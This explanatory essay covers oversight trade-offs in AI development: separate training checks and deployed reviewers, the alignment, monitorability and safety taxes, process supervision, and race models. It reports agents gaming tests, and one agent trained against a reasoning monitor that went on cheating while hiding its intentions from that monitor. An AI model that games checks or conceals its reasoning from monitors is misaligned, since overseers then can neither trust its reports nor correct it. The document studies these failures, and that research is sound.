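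OpenAI designed its training checks and its customer-facing reviewer separately. When it trains models to write code, it uses automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they will be oversensitive. Those checks can use extra information about the task, which makes it unnecessary to guess what the user wanted. The customer-facing reviewer has to handle ambiguous code, and people will switch it off if it wastes their time. OpenAI therefore chose to tolerate somewhat more missed bugs in that reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms.

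Trębacz and colleagues warn that using a single verifier for both training and deployed review risks failure in both. A model trained too hard to satisfy the verifier might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later review less effective. OpenAI therefore found practical reasons, without any rule requiring it, to keep its training signal separate from the check it ships. This supports the separation argument. It also confirms the worry about loosening, since the customer-facing tool is the more lenient one, and customers can tell it to report only the most critical and certain problems.

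The reviewer falls well short of the independent check that the argument needs. It looks for bugs in general, and people can ignore its comments, 52.7% of which lead authors to change their code. It is also the same underlying model that writes the code, given a different task, so the reviewer and the code writer may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks.

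Trębacz and colleagues cannot directly measure whether oversight has weakened, so they compare the reviewer's performance on code written by people and by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Authors acted on 53% of comments about human-written changes and 46% of comments about changes written entirely by Codex. The researchers interpret these rates as suggesting that the reviewer is similarly effective on both and that oversight has not weakened much.

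In another, less reassuring experiment, they gave the reviewer less computing power, and its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. Neither comparison gives much evidence about the bugs that matter most here, because a well-disguised flaw draws no comment for an author to act on and does not appear in a collection of known bugs.

The reviewer's results may also feed back into training. Trębacz listed extra training signals among the benefits of releasing the reviewer, as well as seeing which comments people like and which lead to changes. This is a sensible way to improve the reviewer, but it also turns reactions to the check into another fine-grained signal. Trębacz acknowledged the risk of favouring what OpenAI can measure over what matters in the worst case.

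### What separation would need in order to last

The check must recognise serious failures without having to judge fine differences in quality. Its blind spots must also differ from those of the model it checks, which is hard to arrange when both come from the same training run. The number of alarms can fall while danger rises, so the developer has to measure the catch rate directly, for instance by planting harmful outputs and counting how many the check finds. McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs to test human reviewers.

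At least one check must also stay out of training entirely. This is difficult because a developer that catches its model doing something terrible will want to train it not to do so again. The developer could train on the results of one check and reserve another for measurement. But the reserved check would then be a useful signal left unused, and if the pressure argument is right, someone will eventually propose training on it.

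The organisational requirements may be harder to meet. Whoever runs the check needs the authority to stop a release, and the product team must not be able to change how strict the check is. The check also has to cover the company's internal use of its models. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym evaluation with weaker safeguards than its released products have, to find out what the models could do. A check on released products alone would therefore have missed the attack.

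People with authority also have to hear about a problem. Shah considers poor information flow the default in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people, and thinks companies have to fight it actively just to reach a level that is still bad. What OpenAI's internal team saw in late May closely fits that description.

In a discussion of what ten safety researchers could achieve inside an AI company, Shah objected that almost every useful safety measure changes someone's workflow. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Shah did think it feasible to monitor a company's internal use of AI without making anyone wait for the result. This would disrupt relatively little work, especially if the company combined it with analyses its developers wanted anyway. But such a monitor finds a grave failure only after it has happened, and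 the argument for a separate check depends on being able to reject the output first.

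## Alignment tax: making the safer signal the cheaper one

Making agents wait for a safety check slows them down, and leaving sales figures out of training makes a model less useful. Some safety researchers accept that developers are under pressure to avoid such losses. They expect developers to adopt whichever method reaches a given level of usefulness with the fewest resources, so they try to reduce the resources that good supervision requires. On this view, the most important feature of any oversight proposal is the size of its alignment tax, meaning how much a developer gives up by adopting it.

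### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, measured the alignment tax in time. *Aligning adds time*, from 2017, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. He was puzzled that anyone would dispute this, because strict safety requirements usually add at least that much to other kinds of engineering projects. NASA, for example, got almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line.

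Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between having an AI system that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. The tax is what he gives up by insisting on the former. A summary posted under *AI alignment landscape*, where Christiano shared the talk, notes that part of his scheme for policy work concerns society's ability to pay this tax.

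According to the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In the worst case, aligning a system would make it useless, and nobody could accept that loss.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, defines one of the three, the performance tax, as a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. InstructGPT incurred this tax when its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training.

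A development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to raters. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought his team could later produce a pretty good model within three months because they could reuse much of the data and code.

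Most of the development work costs about the same for a model ten times larger, so that tax becomes easier to bear as models grow. A performance tax recurs with every answer. Leike suggested stating it as the extra computing the safer model needs, when answering, to match the other model's performance. One way to spend that computing is best-of-n, or keeping the best of n answers. A developer that has to do this on a fraction f of its tasks pays a tax of

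f × (n − 1)

because it would have paid for one answer anyway. Always needing best-of-2 is therefore a 100% tax, as Leike says. Needing best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks is a tax of 0.1 × 3 = 30%. Leike writes 4 × 10% = 40%, a slip that counts all four answers, although his figure for best-of-2 counts only the extra one.

Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a rival's, so a developer that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run. By the formula, generating a second answer on just one task in ten creates a 10% tax.

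Leike made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If the alignment work for a new AI system would cost 1% of the system's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a company could probably afford. Leike thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable in some cases. Delay would still matter, since alignment research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

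### Pricing an unused quality signal

Leike was writing about what developers lose by adding alignment training, but his conversion can also measure what they lose by leaving a signal, such as an AI grader's scores, out of training. A developer could train two copies of one pretrained model, with and without the signal, then measure how much more computing per answer the weaker copy needs before independent judges find the two equally good.

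The tax could be large. The poor grader in the best-of-16 example raises quality by 0.53 standard deviations, even though its scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with quality. A rival that trains this gain into its model spends the compute once, while a developer that declines to do so has to make up the difference on every request. If that developer can choose perfectly between answers, generating two is enough, for a tax of 100%. If it chooses using scores that have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, three answers fall just short and four are more than enough, so the tax is between 200% and 300%. Longer reasoning might close the gap with less compute than whole extra answers.

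The judges have to be independent of the signal. In this example, selection raises the grader's own score by 1.77 standard deviations. A developer that used that grader to compare the two copies would overestimate the quality it was giving up by a factor of more than three.

An experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, comes close to measuring what developers lose by leaving a signal unused. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and another model can read it for signs of cheating. During a frontier training run at OpenAI, a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95% of the instances of two widespread coding cheats, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%.

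The researchers then trained a less advanced agent with a reward that required it to pass its tests without setting off a monitor that read only its reasoning. This agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than one trained without the monitor, so it was a better product by ordinary commercial standards. But it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating because the agent had learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

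Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to keep such monitors out of training and accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, which they call paying a monitorability tax. Early in training, the agent trained on the monitor was more capable than the other agent and cheated no more, so a developer that knew when to stop could have kept the gain. The researchers could tell when this was changing only because they had built tasks on which a program could detect cheating, and developers can't do that for most real work.

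OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimates the alignment tax of a different way to keep models easy to monitor. OpenAI trained models with pretraining compute ranging over two orders of magnitude and varied how long each one reasoned. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and its written reasoning reveals more. The developer either uses more compute per answer or accepts slightly lower capability. This is Leike's conversion in practice. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability only on maths, science and coding, and did not count the extra time customers would wait.

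### What safety training costs reasoning models

Academic researchers have more often measured a related loss, usually called the safety tax, which is what a reasoning model loses when it learns to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop.

In an early study, *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. The share of harmful test questions it answered fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Its average score on three maths and science tests also fell by almost half, to below the underlying model's score before reasoning training. The safety training took ten minutes on eight processors, so in Leike's terms this was a large performance tax with very little development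 tax.

His conversion gives some idea of how large the tax was. On AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, the model's score fell from 40% to 13%. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 13% chance of success, and the developer could always recognise a correct answer, three attempts would give a 35% chance of at least one success and four would give 44%. Matching the old score would therefore take four attempts instead of one, a tax of 300%. Both assumptions are generous. Models tend to fail the same problems repeatedly, for example, so the real tax was probably higher.

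Huang and colleagues found that training a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, a safety dataset with long reasoning, lowered its science score by only about one point, much less than other combinations did. Another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, which suggested that training on text similar to a model's own does less damage. In this case it also improved safety less, and the model still answered 42% of the harmful questions.

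In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues had the model reword safety examples before training on them. When a rewording rambled or commented on the task, they used the original instead. *ThinkSafe* (2026) relies on safety data that the model generates itself, and reports tests on larger models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

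| Measured by | Model | Safety training data | Average reasoning score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Short, fixed refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short, fixed refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| *ThinkSafe* | Qwen3-32B | SafeChain | 82.7 → 79.8 |
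| *ThinkSafe* | Qwen3-32B | The model's own examples | 82.7 → 82.9 |

The three groups used different tests, so comparisons are mainly useful within a group. Rewording cut the loss for s1.1-7B from 39 points to 9, while the model's average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. The Qwen3 model that trained on its own examples gave harmful responses less often, with the average rate falling from 19.7% to 5.6%, and it improved slightly in reasoning. That improvement is probably noise, since the 14-billion-parameter version lost about half a point.

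These results undermine the definition of the alignment tax in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), under which safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. Much of the original performance loss came from clumsy data, and careful work removed most of it within about a year. But these results concern the easiest kind of safety to add. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to bring out effective refusals, and they suspect that safety training mostly activates something the model already knows. A similarly small dataset is unlikely to make up for the loss of a signal that teaches a model to do better work.

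### Why process supervision might become expensive

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models, one trained on feedback about each step of a solution (process supervision) and the other on whether the final answer was right. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps selected correct solutions more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions rose. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

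A measured result now supported Ought's hope for process-based systems, yet outcome supervision still became more common. One likely reason is the development tax, which the comparison left out. Process supervision needs someone to judge every step, while a program can check a final answer for almost nothing, so process supervision can perform better and still be more expensive.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align brain-like AI, also expects the performance advantage to disappear. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* he examines a version of process-based supervision favoured by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky. An AI system thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. A supervisor occasionally rates a proposal before anyone carries it out, and the system trains only on these ratings. It is never rewarded for what happens after the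 email is sent, so training can't teach it that manipulating people gets results.

Byrnes agrees that this would prevent the problem, and thinks the tax might be zero or negative for the AI systems of 2023. For systems powerful enough to transform the world he thinks it would be very high, possibly infinite, meaning that they couldn't do anything significant at all. He gives three reasons:

- **Missing context.** A system designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier about its steel. A supervisor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent idea. It isn't enough to confirm that the proposal is reasonable, because the supervisor has to be able to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing.
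- **Hidden uncertainty.** A system proposes buying a $225 laser-safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. It may already know the rule and have learned that supervisors like this sort of request. Supervisors can reward only the questions that look useful to them, which may not be the ones the system needs answered.
- **Reasons people can't follow.** AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a famous move that human experts did not understand at first. Training on supervisors' approval would discourage moves like that.

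A later version of the approach, *MONA* (2025), rewards each step for its immediate payoff plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the future. The system's foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, not from training on long-run results. It therefore has no incentive to learn an opaque strategy that the overseer would not recognise as useful. This is the purpose of the method, but also the source of the drawback Byrnes describes.

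Byrnes hedges this argument heavily. It assumes that powerful AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, through reinforcement learning with a model of the world, and he says it might not apply to language models. He also worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't looked for. His point about missing context seems the strongest, because it depends only on a project being too long for a supervisor to follow, not on how the AI works. Baker and colleagues also found that training an agent on a reasoning monitor, a form of process supervision, made the agent harder to understand.

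The argument damages coarse oversight less than it seems to, because a veto takes far less information than choosing the best proposal. Picking one proposal out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million takes about 20. If Byrnes is right, expensive human supervision is a poor way to make powerful systems useful, so developers have even more reason to get usefulness from outcomes and leave people with the veto. Developers would then train the system on what happened after the email went out, which Karnofsky's proposal was meant to avoid.

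### The negative-tax debate

*The case for a negative alignment tax* holds that researchers have been too pessimistic about the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which made models both less toxic and much more useful. GPT-4, for instance, is better behaved and far easier to work with than its pretrained version. All the leading companies adopted the technique, probably because they couldn't compete without it, and they needed little concern about catastrophe to do so.

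Leike reported that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic found in 2022 that human-feedback training lowered the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. The essay suggests that researchers would ideally find a technique that eliminated extinction risk and improved capabilities so much that every developer had to use it.

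Some commenters thought the example proved less than it seemed to. One argued, as *SAVeR$^2$* does, that a tax cannot go below zero. Raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the improvement comes from rewarding helpfulness. The commenter very much doubted that capabilities would suffer if a company told its raters to ignore harm. Another commenter wanted to compare the technique with other uses of the same money. If a company knows a cheaper way to improve its model, choosing the alignment technique costs it something even when the technique helps.

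Much of the disagreement about the size of the alignment tax comes from what the safer model is compared with. GPT-4 appears to have a negative tax when compared with its raw pretrained version, but no competitor would sell that version as an assistant. The relevant comparison is with a version that had all the same training except the part that makes it safer. Huang and colleagues made roughly that comparison and found a positive tax.

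A third commenter pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average and still leave the nearest safe form of transformative AI harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. A fourth called human-feedback training a huge positive tax, because it teaches models to avoid only what people can recognise as bad, which hides the failures researchers need to see. The essay's defenders replied that without this training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Both claims can be true, because people can recognise and reward a refusal to explain how to make anthrax.

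The essay, written soon after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, treated o1 as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step improves both safety and capability. A commenter objected that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 that way.

A company that cared only about profit would adopt a technique with a negative alignment tax, and so would one that cared only about safety. Adoption therefore doesn't show which kind of company a developer is, or what it would do if safety and usefulness conflicted. This is the largest gap in the alignment tax framing, and it remains even if the negative tax is real. The widespread use of human feedback is thus weak evidence that developers would keep a veto that reduced profits or leave a profitable grader out of training.

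Adopting human feedback doesn't guarantee that a company will keep the part that improves safety. A company that uses human feedback because it helps sell the product will keep adjusting it to increase sales. It can reward helpfulness more and harmlessness less, or ask its raters to be more forgiving, while still using human feedback. The technique as a whole has a negative alignment tax, but the harmlessness part may have a positive one, and a rival can drop that part and keep the rest.

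Lowering the tax is still worthwhile, since more companies will accept a 5% tax than a 50% one. But to see how companies respond to a tax they can't remove, we have to look at cases where one exists. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, launched with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though Leike warned that the products differed in several other ways and that the restrictions may not have been the cause.

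## The argument for not training on work people cannot judge

Efforts to lower the alignment tax assume that developers will keep giving AI systems harder work. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* that developers should instead stop at work that people can judge.

Krueger's example of an ambition to give up is the "AI CEO", an AI system that runs a company. Few people can tell whether a chief executive's decisions are good by looking at them, so the developer would probably have to train such a system on profits or on the opinions of other AI systems. Krueger wants developers to aim for simpler behaviour that people feel they can competently judge, unaided or with conventional tools. He does not count AI systems that learned highly interpretive work through reinforcement learning as conventional, which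 rules out many AI graders. He also wants broad agreement not to build anything more ambitious.

A veto leaves developers free to train a model for any kind of work. Krueger's limit applies to the work itself, and it would remove the reason to use many of the less reliable signals. For example, a developer could still train on detailed expert rankings of translations. But the developer would have no use for a company's profits as a training signal, because it wouldn't be building a model to run a company.

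Limiting training to work people can judge requires them to know what they can judge. The raters who marked faulty ChatGPT training data "flawless" presumably felt competent, so a cautious developer would have to train only on work well within what people feel able to assess.

Krueger concludes that research on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check alone, looks mostly like capability research. He thinks it would be better used to make AI more reliable on tasks that people already feel they can judge. His main objection, which he added to the post later, is that the safety argument tends to be circular. Researchers call a system safe because a safe AI assistant helped them check it, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant.

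A common defence of this research is "If we don't, someone else will". Krueger thinks this argument has some force but wants people to treat it with extreme caution. It can hold for a while and then suddenly stop applying, because at some point one person's refusal has a large effect on what others consider acceptable. That point differs between kinds of research.

### Whether to limit the work or the models

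A long reply, apparently by Paul Christiano, instead attributed the danger to AI systems being smart enough to run a company, whether or not anybody asked them to. If developers kept training smarter models, but only on tasks where the world supplies the feedback, Christiano expected the models to get better at predicting and manipulating whatever the developer can observe, which he called "just asking for a catastrophic failure". He thought that never training models to act in the world wouldn't be safe either, since anyone could cause a catastrophe by giving one a little further training.

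He preferred to build agreement against creating systems smart enough to take over the world. Like Shah, he suspected that making a model of a given size more useful could reduce the risk. He wouldn't oppose a campaign against training language models for complicated work, but he thought it counterproductive to protect that norm by discouraging researchers from aligning systems that do such work.

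Krueger answered that the two limits don't compete, because a world worried and coordinated enough to achieve one could probably achieve the other. He also thought training methods mattered more than Christiano seemed to allow. He wrote that without reinforcement learning or something like it, developers probably wouldn't get agents for a long time. Another commenter pointed out that simple software could turn a question-answering model into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Krueger said he had meant to include that sort of engineering. The commenter replied that someone would do it anyway, and Krueger didn't disagree. On that view, a developer who held back would go without agents while someone else had them.

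Developers have since built agents by both routes. The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but a much weaker model trained in the same way could hardly have broken in.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, apparently wrote the comment in this thread predicting that profit-maximising firms would pursue training beyond human level anyway. He and Krueger both wanted safety researchers to be wary of helping, though Hendrycks made an exception for supervising particular things connected with human values, such as wellbeing. He used his prediction to justify staying out, but people also justify joining in by arguing that someone else will do the work anyway. The prediction doesn't show which choice is right, because it implies only that one researcher's choice makes little difference.

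Another commenter argued that getting AI to do simple things safely is also capability research. Krueger's own plan needs models that learn more from each human judgement, which any developer would want. Krueger largely agreed, but said the norm should be to do less ambitious work properly rather than to attempt the most ambitious work possible and treat safety as secondary. The commenter also thought safety researchers should aim for AI CEOs, partly because less careful organisations will sometimes go ahead. Krueger said he was ambivalent about that.

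The argument does not rely on companies choosing caution by themselves. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Krueger criticised the safety community for being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. He attributed some risks to social dilemmas, in which each party gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off when all of them take it, and thought that foreseeing such risks would not be enough to prevent them.

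### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a dilemma of this kind might affect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

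A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is a parameter called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams are then in the same position, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. It also costs the team ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team wins. The gain and the cost balance at

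s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by departing alone. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
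|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble on low safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

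However, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low.

### Later race models

The result about information has not held up as a general rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a firm that expects its rival to hold back may hold back too. But a firm that can't see whether its rival is holding back can hardly match its restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier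 AI*, summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on a game of this kind, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

In Gan's model, several labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all of them. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing goes into capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but the comparisons are useful. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

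Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because a lab has nothing to gain from racing if it receives everything its rival discovers right away. Knowing only how close a rival is, however, can make a lab race harder.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if an uncontrolled superintelligence would do enough harm compared with the winner's advantage in the race. A country that loses the race still gets something if the winner's superintelligence is safe.

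All these models concern how fast or how carefully developers build powerful AI. Gan leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs. The decision to train on one more quality signal is smaller, and developers make it in a market where several firms can sell products at once.

### Two developers and one signal

Imagine two developers who can each train on an unreliable signal or abstain. The first number in each cell is the row developer's profit and the second is its rival's.

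| | Rival abstains | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer trains** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Training raises a developer's profit by 1, from 3 to 4 if the rival abstains and from 1 to 2 if the rival also trains. It also lowers the rival's profit by 2. Both therefore train and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma.

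Suppose training also causes the trainer a private harm c, perhaps because the model learns to flatter and some customers leave. Training then gives 4 − c instead of 3 if the rival abstains, and 2 − c instead of 1 if the rival trains. In either case, training is the better choice exactly when c is below 1.

That condition includes only the damage the developer bears. If the signal's errors cause damage of 5 and the developer bears 10% of it, c is 0.5 and the developer trains on the signal. If it bears 30%, c is 1.5 and it doesn't. Delaying the damage can have the same effect as shifting it to someone else. If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a harm of 1.5 to itself in five years is equivalent to about 0.93 today, so it trains.

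Race models differ on who bears the harm from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits every firm equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk in the main model falls only on the unsafe developer, and a developer that ignores precautions half the time bears half the full risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe companies earn 2.0 each per round and two safe ones earn 1.0 each. A company earns more in every round by being unsafe, so the only reason for caution is the private risk that unsafe companies build up. A model that puts the damage on the developer makes restraint look easier.

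In the two-developer game, "someone else will" is correct when c is below 1, because the rival trains on the signal regardless of what the first developer does. But a second developer that trains on the signal releases a second flawed model and adds to the damage. The argument therefore excuses joining in only if one flawed model would do as much harm as two.

### Liability, reputation and agreements

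Liability raises c by making the developer pay for damage to other people. In the example with damage of 5, the developer already bears 0.5 and outsiders bear 4.5. Training would stop being profitable once the developer expected to pay a little over 11% of the outsiders' losses. Even that share may be hard to reach, because a victim would have to discover the harm, trace it to the model and win in court, and the developer would have to be able to pay. A patient harmed by an AI system's overconfident advice is unlikely to know that an AI grader had rewarded confidence.

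Liability works least well for the largest disasters. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake, so nobody would be left to collect from. A government would have to charge for the risk in advance, for example through compulsory insurance. Even then, labs would still compete for the prize. Gan calculates that this contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, and that labs' failure to count the danger they impose on one another accounts for the rest. These shares are averages over the order in which the model removes the two causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

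A damaged reputation can hurt a developer even without a court ruling. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this by giving unsafe developers some chance of exposure, in which case nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing. We can add this risk to the two-developer game, with no other private harm and the other payoffs unchanged. If the rival abstains, training becomes less profitable than abstaining once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%, because the developer can earn 3 by abstaining. If the rival trains, the chance has to exceed 50%.

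Between those figures, each developer does best by copying the other, so both may abstain or both may train. This resembles the tipping points Krueger had in mind. At a 40% chance of exposure, a developer that can convince its rival it will abstain gives the rival a reason to abstain too. But if the private harm c is fixed, one developer's restraint never changes what the other should do.

An enforceable agreement could fine any developer that trained on the signal, which works if the fine plus c exceeds 1. Developers could also agree to share profits, as in a windfall clause, which is a promise to share out extraordinary profits from AI. In the two-developer game, pooling just over two-thirds of all profits and splitting the pool equally makes training on the signal unprofitable, because a developer that trains on it has to share its gain and bear part of its rival's loss. Sharing profits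 reduces what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Competition authorities might well object to rivals pooling most of their profits.

### Why outsiders would struggle to check

Developers could also enforce an agreement themselves by abstaining only while their rivals do. A developer that cheats gains 1 in every period until its rival finds out, then loses 1 in every later period because both now train. If a period's profit is worth δ times as much as the previous period's, and discovery takes k periods, the threat deters cheating when

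δ^k ≥ 1/2

If a firm discounts profits by 10% a quarter, the threat of being caught deters it from cheating only if cheating would be discovered within six quarters. A firm could easily break a rule about training signals for longer than that without being discovered.

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from its chips and electricity, but can't tell from these what the model was rewarded for. The finished model contains no record of this either. An overconfident tone, for example, might come from an AI grader, from human raters or from the pretraining text. Finding sales figures and customer records at a company also proves little, because companies need them to run their business.

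A developer could also benefit from a forbidden signal without using it as a reward. It could train the model to imitate answers that a banned grader had picked, so that the training run contained only ordinary text. Or it could train two models on permitted signals and keep the one that sold better. Allowing developers to choose between models this way would leave a large loophole, but a ban would stop a company from responding to its customers at all.

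Auditors who could read the reward code, search the training records and question staff would catch much of this. Developers would be reluctant to give outsiders that access, because their training methods are valuable secrets. Auditors with access might still miss problems, since OpenAI at first overlooked the rise in cheating in its own training run.

Christiano's limit on how capable a model may become is easier to check, since an inspector can at least find a very large data centre. However, better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Breaches of Krueger's limit on uses would also be partly visible. A company could hardly sell an AI chief executive in secret, but it could secretly train one and use it to run its own business.

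## What spending on expert human feedback shows

Outsiders can't easily find out what a developer rewards its models for, but they can find out some of what it buys. If human judgement matters mainly for catching gross errors, spending on it should level off once models rarely make such errors. If finer judgement keeps making models more useful, developers should continue to buy it and should need better-qualified judges as their models improve.

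Spending is still rising. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How strongly this supports the argument about competitive pressure depends on what these companies are buying.

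### What the experts do

Mercor once advertised for lawyers who knew Chinese law, offering $70 to $80 an hour for about two months of remote work. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. *揭秘Mercor*, by the Chinese journalist 周 (2026), reports that candidates sent in a CV, had two interviews with an AI system and did a paid trial before joining the project.

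Some experts compare finished work. For GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, they choose between a model's answer and a human professional's. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) mentions tasks such as filing a tax return for an invented person and making slides for a resort.

Other experts write tasks and rubrics and leave the judging to others. On some Mercor projects, a writer creates a task with a prompt, any files the model will need, a rubric and sometimes a reference answer. A reviewer then approves the task, returns it for changes or rejects it. If a developer finds that its model keeps making mistakes on one type of contract, it can order tasks and rubrics for that type. Either an expert or an AI grader can apply the rubric. Mercor has said that on APEX, its own set of tests, AI scores agreed with human reviewers 89% of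 the time. Mercor therefore pays an expert once for a rubric that an AI grader can use on any number of attempts.

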